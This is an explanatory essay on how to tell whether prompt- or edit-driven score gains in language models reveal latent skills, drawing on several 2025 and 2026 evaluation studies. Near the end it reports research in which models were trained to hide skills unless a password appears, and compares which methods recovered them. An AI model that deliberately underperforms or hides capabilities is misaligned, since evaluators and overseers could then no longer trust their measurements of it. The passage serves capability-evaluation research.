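A prompt can raise a model's score without revealing a hidden skill, though researchers often treat the gain as proof of one. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems in Bangla, chain-of-thought raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, by an average of 23.85 points. *GSM-Plus-BN* concludes that the model has reasoning abilities that stay dormant without explicit guidance. That may be right, but the gain alone does not prove it.

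### Latent and missing abilities

A model has a latent capability for a task if it fails under its ordinary settings but succeeds after a small change that does not contain the solution. To test such a claim, the evaluator has to specify the ordinary settings, the change, and how much the model may write. For example, a testable claim is that a model fails puzzles about ordering six talks when forced to answer, but solves most of them with one added sentence and 2,000 tokens.

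The ordinary score alone cannot show whether an ability is latent or missing. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a model that has the ability and one that lacks it can start from the same score. They propose measuring how much a model has to learn before it succeeds. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, that answer costs log₂(1/p) bits. Their measure adds up the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

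EDL = total cost during training − n × average cost of a new answer after training

Two hypothetical models start at guessing level on four-talk puzzles, log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits per answer, and both reach 0.2 bits after 100 training puzzles. The first improves after a single example, so its total loss is 4.6 + 99 × 0.2 = 24.4 bits and its EDL is 24.4 − 20 = 4.4 bits. The second improves slowly and averages 2.4 bits per answer, so its EDL is 240 − 20 = 220 bits. The first needed little more than a hint about which skill to use, while the second had to learn the skill from the examples.

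A small intervention can sometimes bring out an ability a model already has. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

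### Four reasons for a gain

The simplest explanation for a gain is that the prompt fixes the answer format. The model had the right answer, but the parser could not read it, as with many of Nemotron 9B's direct answers to Vaddi's contract questions. To test for this, the evaluator can save every reply and rescore both methods with the same lenient parser, or ask for the final answer in a second call. Any part of the gain that disappears came from the format. For fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues similarly advise scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, because models learn the format early.

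A prompt can also give the model more computation by making its reply longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so a 300-token reply gets about 60 times as much as a forced five-token answer. The model can also use results it has already written down. To test for this, the evaluator can compare the prompt with a baseline that uses the same number of tokens differently, such as a majority vote over several short replies or meaningless filler text of the same length.

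*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested why adding a plan raised a diffusion language model's accuracy by about 11 points. This kind of model fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Random tokens in place of the plan raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and the plan's own words in shuffled order added another 1.8. The remaining 6.9 points depended on the plan's content. A plausible plan with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points.

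The third possibility is that the gain comes from information or strategy supplied from outside the model. "Let's think step by step" is the same for every puzzle, so it cannot contain the answer to any of them. A planner that reads the puzzle, however, could in principle convey the answer through its choices. Choosing one of nine strategies conveys up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, so two choices could convey more than the 4.6 bits needed to pick one order out of 24. No one has shown that a planner passes on answers this way, but the evaluator can check by using a random planner like the one in the CoPlanner study, or by giving the model choices the planner made for a different puzzle. If the help is a written strategy, the evaluator can ask the small model to write its own and compare the two.

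The last explanation is that the model already had the skill in its weights. To test for it, the evaluator checks whether the unmodified model succeeds under changes that add neither training nor information, such as a different temperature, thinking mode off, or more attempts. The evaluator first has to subtract the successes expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random has a 74% chance of solving the four-talk puzzle at least once in 32 attempts, but only a 4% chance with six talks, because they have 720 possible orders.

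### A small model that could not stop

A study of Qwen3.5-0.8B gives the strongest evidence that a small change can bring out a skill a small model already has. In thinking mode with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model finished reasoning on only one or two of the 500 MATH-500 problems and scored 15.4%.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only a tiny fraction of a model's 873 million weights, the ones that, by Syed's calculation, most affected the model's fit to the training examples. These examples were the model's own correct answers to MATH problems outside MATH-500, written with thinking mode off and then rearranged to look like finished thinking. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

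| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking on, unedited | 15.4 |
| Thinking on, 140 selected weights trained | 39.0 |
| Thinking on, 1,398 selected weights trained | 42.9 |
| Thinking on, 139,750 selected weights trained | 45.5 |
| Thinking on, 1,398 random weights trained | 16.3 |
| Thinking on, 139,750 random weights trained | 43.4 |
| Thinking off, unedited | 41.0 |

Training 140 weights, about one in six million, more than doubled the score. All four tests can be applied to this gain.

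Format repair does not explain the gain. The unedited model scored 15.4% while finishing almost none of its replies, so the scoring must already have accepted correct answers in unfinished replies.

Extra computation does not explain the gain either. The token limit was the same before and after the edit, and the edited model wrote less. Even with a much higher limit, half of the answers from the 1,398-weight edit took fewer than 1,200 tokens. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) also raised the unedited model's limit from 32,768 to 81,920 tokens, which increased its accuracy only from 9.4% to 9.6%.

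Very little information came from outside, since no other model wrote any of the examples and Syed used only an answer key to discard wrong answers. Fifty examples were enough to reach about 40%. Much of the edit also acts as a constant, because it changes parts of the network whose values barely vary from token to token. Syed tested this by adding three fixed vectors to the internal state of the unedited model, which raised accuracy on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8%. Because these vectors are the same for every problem, they cannot contain the solution to any particular one.

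The remaining explanation is that the skill was already in the weights. The last row of the table confirms this, since the model solved 41.0% with thinking mode off and its weights unchanged.

With thinking mode off, the edited models scored 40.2% to 41.4%, the same as before the edit. The improvement carried over to GSM8K, where the score rose from 13.6% to 56.1%, but the unedited model already scored 55.5% with thinking off. The skill was therefore latent only in thinking mode and would have been visible with the mode off. The edit taught the model to stop looping, which is useful, but it taught no new mathematics. It did not help on programming problems.

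The random-weight control is also not decisive. Changing randomly chosen weights failed with 1,398 weights but worked with 139,750, so the choice of weights matters only when very few are changed. Syed tested one model, and even tiny random sets worked in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*.

### Answers beyond the model's reach

Yang and colleagues developed a more formal test on the same model, using a different edit in which MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, directly rewrite 131,072 of the weights. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, this edit raised MATH-500 accuracy from 7.6% to 51.7%. Switching thinking mode off instead raised accuracy to 48.6%, which achieved 93% of the edit's gain.

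The test starts with the 426 problems on which the unedited model hit the token limit in all four attempts. Yang and colleagues sampled that model 32 more times per problem, four times under each of eight changes in how it generates text. These included a higher temperature, a penalty for repetition, and a program that stops loops. A problem is within reach if at least one of the 32 samples solved it. Problems within reach accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers to the 426 problems.

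An edit that adds ability should solve problems the unedited model cannot. Several models had 32 attempts at the 101 remaining problems. The edited model solved 36, while the unedited model with thinking off solved 55, so the edit did not extend what the model could do.

A test like this needs a case in which the model has learned something, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.8-billion-parameter model on correct solutions by Qwen3.5-9B. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned versions solved 72 or 73 of the 101 problems beyond reach, compared with 59 for the unedited model with thinking off and 41 for the GPT-6 Astra edit. On MATH-500, the fine-tuned versions solved between 44 and 52, fewer than the unedited model, so the test could have missed a modest addition to the model's capability there.

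One pair of edits may do more than release a latent skill. Syed combined the GPT-6 Astra edit with the 139,750-weight edit at half strength, and the model solved 62.2% of MATH-500. Yang and colleagues reached 56.1% by voting over four answers from the unedited model with thinking off. Syed chose the half-strength setting from three options using MATH-500 itself and did not test whether the edited model could solve problems that the unedited model could not, so the combined edit may have added ability or only made the model more reliable.

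### Starting the reasoning without a prompt

If a prompt only triggers an ability already in the weights, another trigger should work too. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for one inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

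The researchers compared the features active under direct and chain-of-thought prompts on 1,000 GSM8K training questions and picked the few that most raised accuracy when artificially boosted. In the main experiment, they kept the direct prompt and boosted one or a few features only at the first generated token. The table gives the small models' accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on the three-object version of BIG-Bench Hard's object-ordering task.

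| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: feature boosted | GSM8K: chain-of-thought | Ordering: direct | Ordering: feature boosted | Ordering: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |

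On GSM8K, boosting the feature without asking for reasoning worked almost as well as the prompt. On the ordering task, boosting it raised scores by 5 to 27 points, but the prompt raised them considerably more in three of the four models.

Boosting the feature made Qwen3-0.6B write out its steps, which lengthened its average GSM8K reply from 14 tokens to 357. The experiment shows that the habit of reasoning in writing is already in the weights and that "Let's think step by step" is one of several ways to trigger it. It does not separate the effect of the skill from that of the extra computation, because boosting the feature brings both.

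A second experiment provides evidence against the idea that length alone explains the gain. He et al. suppressed 25 of the features in Qwen3-4B while it answered with chain-of-thought. Its GSM8K score fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its replies became slightly longer. They also wrote a fake chain-of-thought prompt that asked for a restatement with words like "First" and "Next" but no calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did.

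The chain-of-thought scores for the Qwen models are probably too low. Lei and colleagues got 90.1% from Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, about 29 points higher. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's chain-of-thought replies averaged 510 tokens with almost no variation, which suggests that a length limit cut them off. Boosting the feature therefore might not match a complete chain-of-thought run. Such a limit would also make it hard to interpret the finding that neither method helped on GPQA.

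### Whether the written steps matter

A model could in principle choose its answer first and then write reasoning that had no effect on it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether the steps affect the answer. They gave 13 models the first part of a correct GSM8K solution to finish, then did the same with a damaged version. In one problem, the damaged solution said that 9 × 4 = 15. They also tried removing steps and adding irrelevant ones, with 100 problems for each kind of damage. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

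| Model | Wrong calculation | Steps removed | Irrelevant steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −10 | +3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | 0 | 0 |

A single wrong calculation caused the two smallest models to fail more than half of the problems. They used the written number without checking it, while the largest models usually corrected it. Small models therefore use the steps, so one bad instruction from a planner can also mislead them.

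However, the researchers supplied the steps, and the models may have relied on them because the task was to complete a given solution. A closer test for puzzles is to alter the model's own reasoning. The evaluator could let the model reason about the four talks, delete A, D, B, C from its list of remaining orders, and have it continue. If the model still answers A, D, B, C, its answer did not depend on the list.

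### What small models cannot do without writing

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied planning that a model does before it writes anything. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only if it is already preparing to write "accountant".

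In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose "an" some of the time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably. Models below that size could often work out the answer to a small sum but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models nevertheless had internal features for the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times stronger on the examples the models had failed, the models chose "an" far more often. This fits the definition of a latent capability, although the skill is only planning one word ahead.

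Longer plans were rare at every model size. In rhyming couplets, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models often had the rhyme ready at the end of the first line, but they did not build the second line toward it. If a model can barely plan a word ahead silently, it probably cannot arrange four talks silently, so a low score on ordering puzzles when it must answer immediately is weak evidence of what it can do when it writes out its reasoning.

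An ability may also be missing altogether. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason ordinary reinforcement learning failed on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the reward climbed to about 0.3 and then fell abruptly to zero. They searched the models' solutions for keywords that indicate strategies such as self-reflection or decomposition, and found none in the two 0.5-billion-parameter models. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models used some strategies before training, and afterward they used more and scored higher.

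The explanation is reasonable, since reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that sometimes occurs. But the evidence is weak, because a model can check its work without using a keyword, and the same kind of training worked on Qwen2.5-0.5B in the iCLP experiments.

### Strategies from a stronger model

When a strong model writes instructions for a weak one, part of the gain comes from the strong model. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two closed OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and the cheaper o1-mini, whose sizes are undisclosed. The test used 50 Blocksworld tasks, each with five or six blocks and a shortest plan of 16 to 18 moves.

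Without help, o1 solved 88% of the Blocksworld tasks and o1-mini solved 30%. The researchers then had o1 write three general strategies, and o1-mini solved 56%, 50% and 32% with them, or 46% on average. The researchers also wrote their own strategy, which was to put every block on the table and then build the goal tower from the bottom. With it, o1-mini solved 98%.

Two of the four reasons for a gain apply to the jump from 30% to 98%. The handwritten strategy supplied a good plan that o1-mini lacked, and o1-mini had the latent skill to carry out a long sequence of moves nearly without error. More computation cannot explain the gain, because the strategy cut o1-mini's reasoning by more than 4,000 tokens per task.

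Borro and colleagues also let o1-mini retry its failed tasks up to four times. It reached 68% when it received an error message after each failure and 62% when the original prompt was repeated. Most of that gain came from having more attempts and a validator to signal when to stop. On the four-talk puzzle, trying all 24 orders with a validator always succeeds, so a fair comparison gives this help to both methods or to neither.

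Outside plans help less when the weak model can't carry them out. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), weaker models wrote GPU programs using plans based on stronger models' work. The plans mainly reduced errors and did not fully make up for the weaker models' limited reasoning.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

A model's success with written reasoning on short problems may not carry over to long ones. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of more than 23 million logic statements, each with a machine-checkable proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned one group of models to write the proof before giving the verdict and another to give only the verdict. They trained both groups on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

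Writing proofs helped on sets of varied statements that each needed few steps, but hurt on sets of similar statements that each needed many. On statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat the one that wrote proofs by up to 50 points. The proof-writing models made fewer ordinary mistakes overall, but on problems that needed many steps they often never reached a verdict, much like Qwen3.5-0.8B when it gets stuck in loops.

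Ordering puzzles from a single template cover a narrow range of problems, and each added talk increases the reasoning depth. A chain-of-thought gain on puzzles with four talks could therefore shrink or reverse with ten. The comparison with prompting is indirect because Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on proofs, and true-or-false answers leave more room for shortcuts than orderings do.

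### Two readings of a gain

On one reading, a prompt draws out an ability that the model learned in training. The best argument for this reading is that the prompt adds so little information. One fixed sentence that contains nothing about the particular problem raised Llama 3.1 8B's MATH score by 33 points. Interventions that use no words, such as boosting one internal feature, have similar effects. These small changes could not have produced the skill if the weights did not support it.

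On the other reading, the prompt changes the model's working conditions. The model gets hundreds of extra rounds of computation and a place to store intermediate results. The small models rely heavily on what is written there, as their reaction to planted errors shows. The prompt may also cue a familiar solution pattern. Stechly and colleagues found that gains from worked examples in Blocksworld faded as the stacks grew, as one would expect if the model had copied a pattern instead of learning a procedure.

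The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Many people can multiply four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and it would be odd to say that the paper gave them the skill or that they lack it. Similarly, if the evaluator states how much the model may write, it is accurate to say that the weights can solve the task in writing, even though the model also needs the computation it does by writing.

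It is still disputed how general the revealed skill is. If the prompt brings out a real procedure for ordering things, the gain should persist when the evaluator shuffles the labels, adds talks and includes puzzles with no solution, whereas a gain from a memorized pattern should fall quickly. The evaluator can run these checks on any model without access to its internals.

### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

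If a prompt gets a model to solve 50% of the puzzles, well above guessing, the model can solve at least 50%. If the prompt fails, another prompt, more attempts or a little training might still succeed, so an evaluator can easily underestimate a model. In Yang and colleagues' results, 101 of the MATH-500 problems still seemed beyond the model after 32 attempts each, but another 32 attempts each with thinking off solved 55 of them.

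To test how much prompts miss, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to reveal certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those skills without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, while solved examples and writing the start of the reply worked moderately well. Changing the model's internal activity was not effective, although He and colleagues succeeded with a similar method on models that had not been trained to hide skills. Failing to bring out a skill by changing internal activity is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

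*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some way left to improve a model's score, so how much effort evaluators should put into improving it is an open question. Evaluators can only report which methods they tried.

The lower bound holds only if the score isn't inflated by picking the best of many prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 puzzles, and the model's true accuracy is 40% with each. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of the 20 will typically be about 49%. This is another reason to choose the prompt using separate practice puzzles before running the test.

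A trained planner can beat every prompt even if training added no new ability, because the prompts may have been too weak to bring out an ability the model already had. To check, the evaluator can give the untrained model many attempts under varied prompts and settings, then count the puzzles that only the planner solved. The untrained model should also get a second batch of attempts at those puzzles, as in Yang and colleagues' test, because it will be able to solve some of them.
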